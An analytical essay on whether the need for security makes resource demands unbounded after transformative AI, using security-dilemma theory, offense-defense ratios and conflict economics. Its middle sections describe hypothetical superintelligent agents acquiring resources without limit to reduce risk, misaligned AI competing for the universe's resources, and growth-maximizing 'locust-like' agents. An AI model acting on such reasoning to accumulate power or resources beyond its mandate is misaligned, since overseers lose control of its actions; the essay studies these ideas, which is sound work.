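# Security needs as a source of unbounded resource demands after transformative AI

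## Why security may be the exception to satiable wants

A want, such as hunger, is satiable if some fixed amount of resources meets it and more adds little or nothing. Many writers on the long-term future think that most of what people want for themselves is satiable, which makes them hopeful about the world after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the distribution of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI could open up cosmic resources, the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach. If personal wants can be satisfied long before those resources run out, everyone alive could live extremely well on a tiny part of the total.

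Security may be an exception, because what a person, a country or an AI system needs to be safe depends partly on what possible attackers have. A share of resources that is ample for a comfortable life may offer no protection if others hold a million times more.

### The case that personal wants run out

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in the richer countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century. He divided needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbors have, and Keynes thought growth might satisfy these sooner than most of his readers expected. People feel relative needs only because meeting them puts people above others. Keynes wrote that these "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general standard of living.

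Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggested that humans might do 90% as well with 0.01% of all resources as with all of them. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"* objects that they never explain why. Presumably they assume diminishing returns, so that past some high standard of living, each further unit of resources improves a life by less than the one before. The post also notes that Bostrom had earlier doubted this assumption, because a world with digital minds might offer humans new, resource-intensive ways to reach very high well-being.

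The physical scale makes the suggestion easier to take seriously. According to Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), about 20 billion galaxies are close enough for something leaving Earth today to affect them. The number is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so light leaving Earth today can never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. That limit would change if the standard cosmological model is wrong about the acceleration. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, the total is 2 × 10²¹ stars, toward the low end of Ord's range of 10²¹ to 10²³. That is about 240 billion stars for each of the 8.3 billion people alive. One-millionth of the total would still give each person about 240,000.

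These figures depend on how far and how fast anyone can travel. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies that settlers could colonize lower, at about 4 billion. Speed matters more, because reachable volume grows with the cube of speed. Ord calculates that a top speed of 10% of light speed would bring only a thousandth as much matter within reach.

| What people can reach | Total stars | Equal share per person | Share per person if people together get one-millionth |
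|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion galaxies | 2 × 10²¹ | 240 billion stars | 240,000 stars |
| 4 billion galaxies | 4 × 10²⁰ | 48 billion stars | 48,000 stars |
| 20 billion galaxies' range, cut by a top speed of 10% of light | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 240 million stars | 240 stars |
| The Milky Way only | 10¹¹ | 12 stars | one star per 83,000 people |

Even someone in the bottom right corner, with one part in 83,000 of a Sun-like star, would have about 400 million times the power that all of humanity uses now. Ord puts the Sun's output at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity's use at about 12 trillion watts.

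In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that some self-interested wants may keep growing with resources, though they grant that such wants typically show fast-diminishing returns. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want thousands of blissful copies of themselves, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. The paper also cites how little billionaires give away. They hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about satiety because it measures only giving. People whose wants had run out, and who had no strong cause to support, would also be expected to save their money rather than spend it or give it away. Still, nothing rules out personal wants that grow in step with resources,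 and a few people with such wants could claim a great deal.

### Why a generous share might not be a safe one

Satiable wants would make bargains easy. The Forethought essay imagines a society in which most people have ordinary ideas of a good life and a smaller group wants to maximize total well-being. The majority takes the Milky Way, the smaller group takes all the other galaxies, and both get nearly everything they wanted. But on the count above, the majority would hold one galaxy and the smaller group about 20 billion, so the bargain would serve the majority well only as long as the smaller group kept to it.

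Large gaps would also appear between individuals if the stars were divided according to present wealth. *If the stars were given out today* calculates that division using 2022 estimates of global wealth and the same 2 × 10²¹ stars. The poorest 40% of people, those with less than $10,000, would each get about 3% as many stars as the Milky Way contains. The 26 people with more than $50 billion would each get around 5 million Milky Ways. The author finds it hard to imagine anyone's appetites going unsatisfied. That seems right about appetites, but each of the 26 would still have roughly 150 million times as many stars as a typical person in the poorest group.

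Keynes left this problem out by assumption. His forecast that the economic problem could be solved within a century assumed "no important wars", and he listed the determination to avoid wars and civil dissensions among the things that would govern how fast plenty arrived. The relative needs he described were about status. Security is also a relative need, because the amount required rises with what others hold. It is harder to give up than status, since a person who fails to be safe may lose everything else, while one who fails to own the grandest monument in the galaxy loses only that. But two people can both be safe, even though they cannot both be superior to each other. It is harder to say whether they can both be safe without using many resources, a question that scholars of international politics have studied for decades.

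### The security dilemma and the offense-defense balance

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, as the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* recounts. It describes a situation in which the steps one party takes to be safe make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The best-known analysis is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. It begins from the fact that states have no authority above them to enforce agreements, and contrasts their position with a householder's. Someone who fears burglars can put bars on the windows, which threaten nobody but burglars. If bars were useless and the only protection was a band of armed men, who could rob the house next door as easily as guard this one, the neighbor would have reason to hire a slightly larger band, even if neither household had ever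 wanted anything the other owned.

Jervis thought that states often have no purely defensive way to protect themselves and must rely on forces that could also attack others. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade, whatever the British intended. Good intentions today would not remove the threat, because governments cannot bind their successors.

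How bad the dilemma gets depends largely on the offense-defense balance, which is the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of defending. For the householder, this means the price of bars compared with the price of tools that cut through them. Jervis proposed asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack. The number of dollars it must spend is the defense cost ratio, or θ. At a θ of 0.1, ten cents of defense offsets a dollar of attack.

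When θ is well below 1, conditions are defense-dominant, and Jervis argued that arms races then tend to die out. If one side adds to its forces, the other can restore its safety with a smaller addition, the first responds with a still smaller one, and the buildup levels off. With a large enough defensive advantage, a state can accept forces much smaller than its rival's. When attack is much cheaper than defense, a state that wants only to keep what it has may find that it can be safe only by expanding, and so it acts like an aggressor. Buffer zones can also drive expansion, since the buffer then needs protecting. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that at every discussion of India's defense he found a new region to guard, with the gateways "getting further and further away from India".

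Jervis separated the cost of offsetting a rival's forces from whether a state would gain by striking first with the forces it already has. An advantage to striking first makes a crisis dangerous even between parties with modest arsenals. It also matters whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, as they can with window bars. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what a rival does and need not match every increase in arms. Governments facing identical threats can also differ in how much they will spend for a little more safety, so the amount a party "needs" always depends partly on how much risk it will accept.

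Other scholars doubt that the balance between offense and defense matters that much. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, defends a structural realist theory, which explains states' behavior mainly by the absence of any authority above them. According to the theory, great powers always face the security dilemma, and it almost invariably drives them to compete for the means to security. If the same is true of the owners of star systems, their rivalry would continue even if defense required few resources. But Rosato's conclusion is about how often great powers compete, and rivals can compete forever without using a growing share of their resources.

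Collective security, in which all members agree to act together against any member that attacks another, is one proposed way out. On the householder's street, everyone would promise to act against any resident who broke into a neighbor's house, so nobody would need a private band. Unlike an ordinary alliance, the agreement covers aggressors inside the group. The League of Nations and the United Nations were both based on this principle, which has proved difficult to put into practice. It would appeal to small owners because their safety would depend on the combined resources of the other members, and much less on their own share. The danger is that the members with the most resources might fail to help, or might be the attackers.

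### Large, relative and unbounded needs

Safety could require a lot of resources without requiring an unlimited amount. Let R(x) be the amount an owner must hold to be safe when others hold x.

A need is large but bounded when R(x) is a big fixed number. If protecting a home against every possible attack took the output of a thousand stars and never more, security would be a satiable want. In the table's first row, even the one-millionth share would cover it 240 times over.

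A need is relative when R(x) rises with x, but R(x) may still level off. Suppose an owner deters attack by hiding weapons that would survive a first strike. A richer rival can search harder, so the owner must hide more weapons. But if the rival cannot find some hiding places however hard it searches, the requirement eventually stops rising and a fixed share is again enough.

A need is unbounded if no fixed amount of resources would always satisfy it, because the amount required keeps rising as others acquire more. "Unbounded" does not mean infinite here, since reachable resources are finite.

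An unbounded need can still require only a small share of resources. Suppose that to be safe, a person needed one star for every trillion that others held. This requirement would keep rising as rivals grew, but against a single rival holding every other reachable star it would be about 2 billion stars, less than 1% of an equal share of 240 billion. Someone who had accepted 240,000 stars as plenty would fall far short of it. So how steeply the requirement rises matters as much as its lack of a ceiling, and so does the size of the share people accept when thinking only about comfort.

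### What could count as evidence

All the evidence is indirect, because nobody has lived through the period after transformative AI or seen how owners of galaxies treat one another. Philosophers from Hobbes to Bostrom have asked whether the pursuit of safety has a natural stopping point. Their arguments can show what follows from certain motives, but not how common those motives will be. Formal models give the required share as a function of θ and the number of rivals, but nobody has measured θ for weapons that do not yet exist. Experimenters can watch people and AI agents choose between arming and cooperating, but the stakes are small and the experimenters decide in advance what an attacker must give up.

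The history of states includes actual military budgets and conquests, but it all comes from one planet, where rivals trade with each other, breathe the same air and can reach one another within hours. From physics, we can estimate the distances and energies that an attack between stars would involve. These limit what an attacker could do, but they don't show who would want to attack. Past treaties and international organizations show how governments keep and break promises to one another, but they relied on human inspectors and commanders, and advanced AI may replace both.

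## Philosophical arguments that safety has no fixed price

### Hobbes on power after power

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that everyone has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". Greed was only part of his explanation. People want to be sure they can enjoy good things later as well as now, and whatever protects them today may fail tomorrow if someone stronger comes along. Even a person who would be content with moderate power seeks more, because "he cannot assure the power and means to live well" without it.

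Hobbes went on to explain where the danger comes from, in five steps:

1. People are roughly equal in ability. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger.
2. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want something that they cannot both have become enemies.
3. Anyone who plants or builds something worth having can expect others to join forces and take it, and perhaps to kill the owner. Whoever takes it is then in the same danger.
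4. Since people cannot trust one another, the most reasonable protection is to act first, and to master as many others as possible until nobody left is strong enough to be dangerous.
5. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Those who would be happy "within modest bounds" cannot survive for long by defense alone, so they must expand as well.

The last step threatens people whose wants can be satisfied, because their own moderation does not help them if a few of their neighbors enjoy conquest.

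Hobbes thought people could stop pursuing safety once nobody was left who could endanger them. Kings who had made themselves safe, he thought, turned to other desires, such as fame, comfort or flattery. On this account, the need for safety can be satisfied, but only at a level of dominance that only one party at a time can reach.

Later in the book Hobbes described a much lower threshold. He argued that no fixed number of people is enough to protect a group's members, because the size must be judged "by comparison with the enemy we fear". A group is large enough when the enemy's advantage is not obvious enough to tempt him to attack. This makes security a relative need, but the required amount R(x) could be well below x.

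Hobbes argues that not everyone can settle for the lower threshold, because people who only defend themselves cannot last beside people who keep conquering. Whether he is right depends on how many resources defense takes compared with attack. Suppose a conqueror and a moderate owner start with equal resources, and the conqueror absorbs one neighbor after another of the same size. If defense takes as many resources as attack, the moderate owner is in danger after the first conquest. If it takes a tenth as many, the owner is safe until the conqueror has ten times the owner's resources.

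The premise of equality also fits badly with the conclusion. If a lone plotter can kill the strongest person alive, becoming stronger gives little protection against plotters. Strength helps against an open attack by a coalition, but growing stronger also gives others a reason to form one. Jervis observed that coalitions of rough equals usually fight to preserve the existing order, and that a shared interest in stopping any one state from dominating holds them together.

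Hobbes also described a case in which his argument leads to a milder result. Kings have no authority above them, and he compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. Yet he admitted that their subjects carry on with their work and do not suffer the misery of individuals without a government. Jervis explains that states are much harder to kill than people, so they can wait to see what others intend. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore small disturbances in Europe because it was an island and politically stable. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' internal affairs. An owner with property spread across many star systems might resemble Britain more than Austria, and either state more than a man asleep in his house.

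### Herz and Jervis on parties that want only safety

Hobbes's last step relies on some people who love conquest, but John Herz's account of the security dilemma doesn't require any group to love conquest or want what another owns. His article *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) begins with groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group has reason to fear that others will attack, dominate or destroy it, so it acquires power, and the others respond in kind. Since no group can ever feel entirely secure, Herz expected a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

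The total buildup in such a circle depends on the defense cost ratio, θ. Suppose one side adds 100 units of arms, and the two sides then take turns adding just enough to offset the other's latest addition. If θ is 0.5, the additions are 100, 50, 25 and so on, and their total never passes 200. If θ is 1, every addition is 100 and the total grows without limit. If θ is 1.2, each addition is a fifth larger than the one before, and the tenth response is about six times the original buildup. Herz's premises are compatible with all three outcomes.

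The calculation also assumes that whatever one side buys for protection alarms the other. If others can recognize the purchase as defensive, like the householder's window bars, the buildup ends with the first addition. Jervis combined this variable with the offense-defense balance to get four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: states that want only to keep what they have must act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close, given what its leaders believed. | Arming still alarms others, but all sides may be able to get the security they need. Jervis thought most periods of history were closest to this. |
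| **Others can tell them apart** | States can arm without alarming each other, and an aggressor's purchases give warning, but aggression may succeed. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. Europe before 1914 would have been here if its leaders had understood their weapons. |

Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders misjudged the balance between attack and defense. Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, and most governments expected the next one to be the same, with a large advantage for whoever moved first. But trenches and machine guns made defense far stronger than attack. States had armed and rushed to strike because they overestimated θ. The owners of star systems would find θ even harder to estimate because they would have no earlier wars between stars to learn from, and a cautious owner would probably guess high.

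Weapons are also hard to classify as offensive or defensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that the classification depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, then the British foreign secretary, replied that there could be clear cases even without a sharp line. Jervis agreed with Simon and gave examples. A fixed fort cannot be used to invade another country. Russia built its railroads to a wider gauge than its neighbors did, which hindered invading armies and would also have hindered a Russian attack abroad.

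But even a fairly pure defense can make an attack possible. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover its troops. In 1936, according to Churchill, the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, Central European countries would see that France could not help them.

Nobody can defend a city against nuclear weapons, yet Jervis thought their effects resembled those of a strong defense. Security depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a surprise attack, and two rivals can both have it at once. If one spends heavily on trying to destroy the other's missiles before launch, the other can cancel the effort by spending much less on protecting them. Jervis estimated in 1978 that the United States spent less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack. This kind of safety works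 only against an attacker that has something to lose and cares about losing it.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a formal model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. As the offensive advantage grows, the states' welfare first falls and then rises, so a moderate advantage for attack can be worse for them than a large one. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, because small arsenals are then enough to deter attack.

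### When both sides can be safe at once

If two owners could each turn everything they have into offensive weapons, both can be safe only if defense takes no more resources than attack. Let them hold amounts a and b, and let θ be the amount of defense needed to withstand one unit of attack. The first owner is safe if a ≥ θb, and the second is safe if b ≥ θa. If both hold, then a ≥ θb ≥ θ²a, which is possible only if θ is 1 or less. When θ is exactly 1, the owners must hold equal amounts. When θ is above 1, each would have to hold more than the other, so at least one is in danger however much they both acquire.

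When θ is below 1, the richer owner can hold up to 1/θ times as much as the poorer one before the poorer one is in danger. Japan and the United States argued over this ratio at the London naval conference of 1930. Both sides thought Japan needed fewer ships than the United States, because an American fleet would have to cross the Pacific to fight. Japan asked for 70% as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans insisted on 60%. The Japanese spokesman said the difference would allow America to attack, and American naval officers agreed that the lower figure would endanger Japan's control of its home waters.

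The gap would be far larger in the bargain that Forethought imagines, where the majority gets one galaxy and the smaller group gets about 20 billion. If the majority's need rose in proportion to the smaller group's holdings, the majority would be safe only if θ were below one part in 20 billion.

That result relies on two assumptions that may be false. The first is that the smaller group could convert all its galaxies into weapons before the majority noticed and responded. If offensive preparations are slow and easy to recognize, only existing weapons matter in the short run, and both sides might be safe for a time even with θ above 1. The second is that the need keeps rising in proportion. It would not if the majority could hide its retaliatory weapons well enough. The calculation also leaves out coalitions, which make it harder for everyone to be safe.

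### Bostrom on an agent with no rivals

An agent might keep adding to its defenses even with no known enemy. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers a superintelligent singleton, meaning a single decision-maker at the highest level that faces no serious rival. He argues that even if it cared only about one small region, such as its home planet, it would have a reason to harvest resources far beyond that region. It could use them for backup systems, ever-stronger perimeter defenses, and computers that work out how to run the home region better.

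Each addition would probably help less than the last. But resources would also keep getting easier to acquire, because building and launching one self-replicating probe could be enough to colonize a large part of the observable universe. As long as the benefit of the next star outweighs the effort of acquiring it, the agent has a reason to continue. Bostrom concludes that the process could continue indefinitely.

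Impatience would not stop an agent from acquiring more resources. An agent that discounts the future cares very little about resources it will gain in 100 million years, but it cares equally little about the resources it will use then to launch a probe to get them. Even a tiny goal might not stop it. An agent that wants only 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check that there really were 32, and then check again, as long as checking didn't use up anything it cared about.

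This argument rests on residual risk, the chance of disaster that remains after all precautions taken so far. For a singleton, the disaster could be a fault in its own systems, a natural event or an unknown civilization. Rivalry plays no part, so R(x) does not apply here. The amount of resources the agent uses depends on how fast its risk falls as it uses more, and on what it must give up to get them.

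Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove a version of the claim about resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide a universe into regions and give an agent a utility function that adds up the value of each region's final state. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that may borrow resources but returns at least as much as it uses, as when solar panels generate at least as much energy as went into making them. If a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to yields resources that let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. The same holds if the agent cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

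Their example is a universe made of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit for energy and use energy to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere it cares about. If enough zeros are left to flip, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. But once every bit it cares about is a 1, it has no further use for energy. The agent also knows exactly what its actions will do, so it has no residual risk to reduce. Bostrom supplies this missing part of the argument: adding risk to the model could give the agent a use for resources that never runs out.

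How many stars the agent would take can depend heavily on what it must give up to get each one. Suppose its home is worth as much to it as 1,000 stars, and its chance of losing the home starts at 10%. In the middle column below, each star used for defense removes 90% of the remaining risk. In the right-hand column, the returns diminish more slowly, and the risk is 10% divided by the number of stars in use.

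| Cost of getting and using each star | Stars used if each removes 90% of the remaining risk | Stars used if risk is 10% divided by the number of stars |
|---|---|---|
| One star's worth | 2 | 10 |
| A thousandth of a star's worth | 5 | about 316 |
| A millionth of a star's worth | 8 | 10,000 |
| Nothing | No limit | No limit |

These invented figures illustrate that cheap stars and free stars lead to very different demand. When stars become a million times cheaper, the agent wants four times as many in one column and a thousand times as many in the other. It wants an unlimited number only when they are free.

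A singleton that cares about one planet comes close to that situation, because it has no other use for the stars and nobody else wants them. In a universe with other owners, keeping a star means giving up whatever somebody else would trade for it. If an extra star adds very little to its owner's safety, the owner would trade it for almost anything. Bostrom himself limits the claim in a similar way, saying that expansion may not be worth the resources for agents that lack efficient technology, and that latecomers may find everything taken. He adds that nobody yet fully understands how the possibility of powerful rivals would change the reasoning.

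The exception is an owner that puts safety above everything else. It would give up any amount of comfort for another star that made it even slightly safer. But almost everyone accepts some risk of death in exchange for convenience.

### Agents that want growth itself

An ordinary arms race leaves both sides worse off than a shared limit would. If two owners each spend half their income on weapons that cancel out, both would gain by agreeing to spend a tenth. The same is true of a race to colonize galaxies in which everyone wastes fuel to arrive first. Such agreements may be hard to reach, but everyone has a reason to want one.

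That would no longer be true if some agents valued growth for its own sake. Such agents, which some writers on the long-term future call "locust-like", want to acquire and consume resources as fast as possible, for no further purpose. They have no reason to accept a limit on growth, because growth itself is what they want. If they also value weapons for their own sake, their neighbors can't bargain them out of an arms race either.

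The worry arose partly as a reply to an idea from AI safety called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an AI could use, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous one that gains them about as much influence. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano imagines that AI systems with goals people do not share control 1% of the world's resources, while people control the other 99%. He asks whether people could expect 99% of the universe's resources to go to things they like. Jessica Taylor had argued that they could. If people form 99 groups, and each acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry all 100 parties end up with equal influence.

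If the assumption is true, a moderate owner can keep its share of the universe by copying its most ruthless competitor, then using the resources it gains for what it wants. Staying safe could still take a lot of resources for a long time. A competitor that reinvests everything would outgrow an owner that stopped to enjoy its wealth, so the owner might have to postpone most of its enjoyment until no resources were left to claim.

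Locust-like agents, which burn resources to spread faster, are a problem even for an owner willing to wait. Suppose an agent could reach the next galaxy 1% sooner by burning up a whole galaxy. An owner that wants to fill galaxies with happy people, or even with paperclips, could copy this strategy only by destroying the galaxies it wants to fill. Someone who refuses to lie or steal, or who has to protect fragile human bodies, is at a similar disadvantage against a competitor without those constraints.

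*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* adds more ordinary cases. AI systems and institutions may be easier to build if success at their goals is easy to check, and simple goals may be easier to coordinate around. Taylor's argument also requires a zero-sum contest, in which one party's gain is always another's loss. Real contests are not zero-sum, and a party can gain an advantage by threatening to destroy things that others value.

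In an ordinary arms race, every party would prefer a smaller arsenal, so better monitoring and firmer promises could help all of them. These failures call for different remedies because one party prefers the race, and the others can only outcompete it or stop it from becoming powerful. Stopping it might mean controlling what kinds of agents anyone may create, which carries its own dangers, including tyranny.

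The argument does not show that such agents will exist. A search through all possible values will probably find some that give a competitive advantage, but this is little evidence of which values powerful agents will actually have. More realistically, competition may gradually favor agents that care more about growth than their neighbors do.

An agent that refuses to disarm can still be deterred from attacking. In the simplest case, an agent that wants to grow is a predatory attacker, meaning it attacks only if it expects to gain more resources than it uses. A neighbor could deter it with defenses that take few resources to maintain but make an attack use more than it would gain. This kind of deterrence would fail against a destructive attacker, which will use resources to harm or remove a rival whether or not it gains any. An agent that enjoyed burning resources might be closer to a destructive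 attacker, since the resources lost in a war would not deter it.

### Rivalry, residual risk and uncertainty about intentions

In all four arguments, some danger remains that more resources would reduce, and no outside authority can guarantee protection against it. Hobbes's remedy was to create such an authority, a sovereign strong enough to keep everyone in awe. Without one, the demand for safety can come from three sources, and what would end the demand depends on its source.

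Rivalry makes the resources needed for safety depend on what others hold. Hobbes's conquerors and locust-like agents both create this kind of need. Learning more about them would not help, because they really are dangerous. A low θ would help, as would a form of protection that stops requiring more resources as the rival grows.

Some risk would remain even if every rival disappeared. An owner could always use another star to reduce it, but past some point would not give up much to get one. This risk is therefore a much smaller obstacle to sharing the universe than rivalry is, unless the owner refuses to accept any risk at all.

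Herz's groups keep arming even when none of them wants to attack, because they are uncertain about each other's intentions. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* defines a trustworthy state as one whose best response to cooperation is to cooperate in return. Two trustworthy states can still end up in conflict if each doubts the other, or doubts that the other trusts it. The paper relates its argument to Herbert Butterfield's 1951 point that no leader can ever know what is in another leader's mind.

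In R(x), distrust determines how much of what others own must count toward x. An owner who could be sure that most neighbors were peaceful would need to guard only against the rest. Governments cannot give lasting assurance of this kind, but Bostrom suggests that advanced artificial agents might, by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting others verify that they had.

The three sources can also reinforce one another. Suppose a peaceful owner claims a few thousand unused stars to reduce an already tiny risk. Its neighbors cannot tell whether it is expanding to defend itself or to attack, so they arm in response. If θ is well below 1, the owner can offset their buildup with few resources, and the escalation stops. If θ is near or above 1, a precaution with little benefit has started an arms race, and the owner would have been safer leaving the stars alone.

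## Formal models of how much a defender must hold

### A worked example with one attacker

A simple illustrative model shows how much the answer depends on what the attacker wants. Let all reachable resources total 1, with a defender holding s and a single attacker holding the remaining 1 − s. As before, offsetting one unit of attack takes θ units of defense.

A destructive attacker may spend everything it has to remove the defender. The defender then needs θ(1 − s) units of defense, and it has only s to spend. It can be safe only if s ≥ θ(1 − s), which rearranges to

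s ≥ θ/(1 + θ).

The defender needs half of all resources when θ is 1, and about 1% when θ is 0.01. A defender exactly at this threshold uses everything it has for defense. If it also wants an amount c for other purposes, it needs a share of (θ + c)/(1 + θ).

A predatory attacker is easier to stop, because it compares what it would spend with what it would gain. Let the defender hold h and spend d of that on defense. The attacker must spend d/θ to break through, and it would gain only what the defender has left, h − d. Attacking doesn't pay if d/θ ≥ h − d, which means that

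d ≥ h × θ/(1 + θ).

The fraction is the same as before, but it now applies to the defender's own holdings, and the attacker's wealth no longer appears in the formula. Security is therefore a relative need when the attacker is destructive, but works like a tax on the defender's holdings when the attacker is predatory.

The table below applies both formulas to the 2 × 10²¹ stars counted earlier. The right-hand column is for a person who holds an equal share, which is 240 billion stars.

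| θ | Stars an owner must hold if a destructive attacker has all the others | Stars an owner of 240 billion must spend to deter a predatory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²¹ | 120 billion |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 billion |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 240,000 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 240 billion | 29 |

The bottom row shows one person among 8.3 billion equal owners facing all the others combined. That person can be safe from a destructive attack only if θ is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ or less, so that a dollar of defense offsets more than $8 billion of attack. A bloc holding one-millionth of everything, or 2 × 10¹⁵ stars, needs a θ of about 10⁻⁶ or less. If 8.3 billion people divided that millionth equally and each had to defend themselves alone, θ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁶ or less. Pooling their defenses makes the maximum θ billions of times higher, provided that one member's defenses also protect the rest.

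These results assume that both sides have equal technology, that the defender has no allies, and that the attacker cannot seize the defenses. They also assume that θ is the same in a small war and a large one. Changing the assumptions can change the answer a great deal:

- If the attacker's technology makes each unit of its resources ten times as effective, θ is in effect ten times higher.
- If the attacker can capture the defenses intact and use them, its prize is all of h, and the defender must spend θh. At a θ of 1, that is everything it owns, and above 1 no amount of defense deters a predator.
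- If the attacker gets most of its weapons back after winning, war costs it less. With a θ of 0.1 and an attacker that loses only a tenth of its force, the defender must spend half of what it has, not 9%.
- If a destructive attacker would give up only 1% of its wealth to remove a rival, the defender can survive with a θ about 100 times higher than in the table.

The last change may matter most for small owners. Few attackers would spend everything they have to remove a neighbor that owns a billionth of the universe. But if an attacker owned nearly everything, 1% of its resources would still be tens of millions of times as much as an equal share, so even a mild wish to harm others would be dangerous.

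### When arms buy only better odds

In the θ model, a defender just above the threshold is perfectly safe and one just below it is lost. Economists who study conflict usually replace this cliff with a contest function, which turns the two sides' arms into each side's chance of winning. In the most common version, if the sides have G₁ and G₂ units of arms, the first side wins with probability

G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ).

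The number m, called decisiveness, measures how much a lead in arms raises a side's chance of winning. A side with twice its rival's arms wins 59% of the time when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1, and 97% when m is 5. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) suggests that m was higher in the Thirty Years' War, with its large armies and artillery, than in the time of medieval feudal levies.

The cost ratio fits into the same formula if each unit of the defender's arms counts as 1/θ units. A defender that wants a 99% chance of surviving then needs θ × 99^(1/m) units for each unit the attacker has. That is about 2.5 times the old threshold when m is 5, about 10 times when m is 2, and 99 times when m is 1. The requirement still rises in proportion to the attacker's arms, but it now also depends on how much risk the defender will accept. Low decisiveness (a small m) gives the weaker side a better chance, and it means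 either side needs far more arms to be nearly certain of winning.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer, who did much of the early work on these functions, pointed out that the ratio formula is only one of two basic families. In the other, a side's chances depend on the difference between the two arsenals, which is much worse for a small owner. Suppose an owner with 1 unit of arms faces a rival that doubles its arsenal from 100 units to 200. The owner can restore its old odds by adding 1 unit under the ratio formula, but must add 100 under the difference formula.

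In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer asked when rivals with no authority above them can coexist. Each contestant divides its effort between producing things and fighting to take or keep resources. Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns (a low enough m) and incomes stay above the minimum a contestant needs to survive. Otherwise it breaks down, either into formless disorder or into an organized system such as a hierarchy.

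The decisiveness of conflict, m, determines whether an initial lead grows or shrinks. Suppose two owners fight repeatedly over the same resources, each spending the same fraction of its holdings on arms, and split the resources each time in proportion to their odds of winning. One owner starts with twice as much as the other. If m is 0.5, its lead shrinks to 1.4 to 1 and then to 1.2 to 1. If m is 2, its lead grows to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1. Hobbes's fear that conquerors will outgrow moderate neighbors is therefore justified when m is high, even if no one starts with much of an advantage, but when m is low, conquerors gain less and less for their effort.

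### Why arming has a price

Skaperdas, building on Hirshleifer's work, presents a basic model of how fighting over wealth uses some of it up. Two countries each split their resources between "guns" and "butter", which stands for everything people consume. The winner of a war takes all the butter that both have produced. The countries settle at a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only its own split.

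In the model, if the two countries are equally productive and m is no higher than 1, together they spend a fraction m/(1 + m) of all resources on guns. That is 9% when m is 0.1, a third when m is 0.5, and half when m is 1. Each country stops arming when one more gun would take away more butter than the improved odds are worth. With more resources, the countries buy more guns but don't spend a larger fraction of their resources on them.

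The model also implies that a country's initial resources can have very little effect on its power, which Skaperdas calls a "curious result." When m is 1, each country spends a quarter of their combined resources on guns, so a country with 25% of all resources has an even chance against one with 75%. The richer country has enough resources to overwhelm its neighbor, but making more guns would leave it with less of the butter it wants.

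If the poorer country has less than 25% of the total resources, it puts everything into guns, and its chance of winning equals the square root of its share. An owner with one-millionth of all resources would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. One of 8.3 billion people with equal shares, facing all the others as a single rival, would have a chance of about 1 in 91,000.

These numbers are good for the small owner only if the two sides divide the butter according to their odds instead of fighting. The owner of a millionth then ends up with about a thousandth, a thousandfold gain, whereas in a fight it would almost certainly lose everything. It would be rash to count on this result, because it requires a rich rival that cares only about butter, can lose all of it, and does not mind risk. Skaperdas notes that when countries are risk-averse or produce different kinds of goods, greater resources bring greater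 power under a wide range of conditions.

In this model, a country that is worse at making butter gives up less by making guns, so it makes more of them. When m is 1 and one country is four times as productive as the other, the less productive one has twice as many guns and wins two-thirds of the time. Skaperdas compares this to the tribal federations of Central Asia that conquered richer, settled states from Rome to China. The historian Ibn Khaldun theorized from such cases that each wave of conquerors grows soft and falls to the next. Skaperdas also cites work by Gonzalez showing that a country might reject a better technology even if it were free, because greater productivity would weaken its position.

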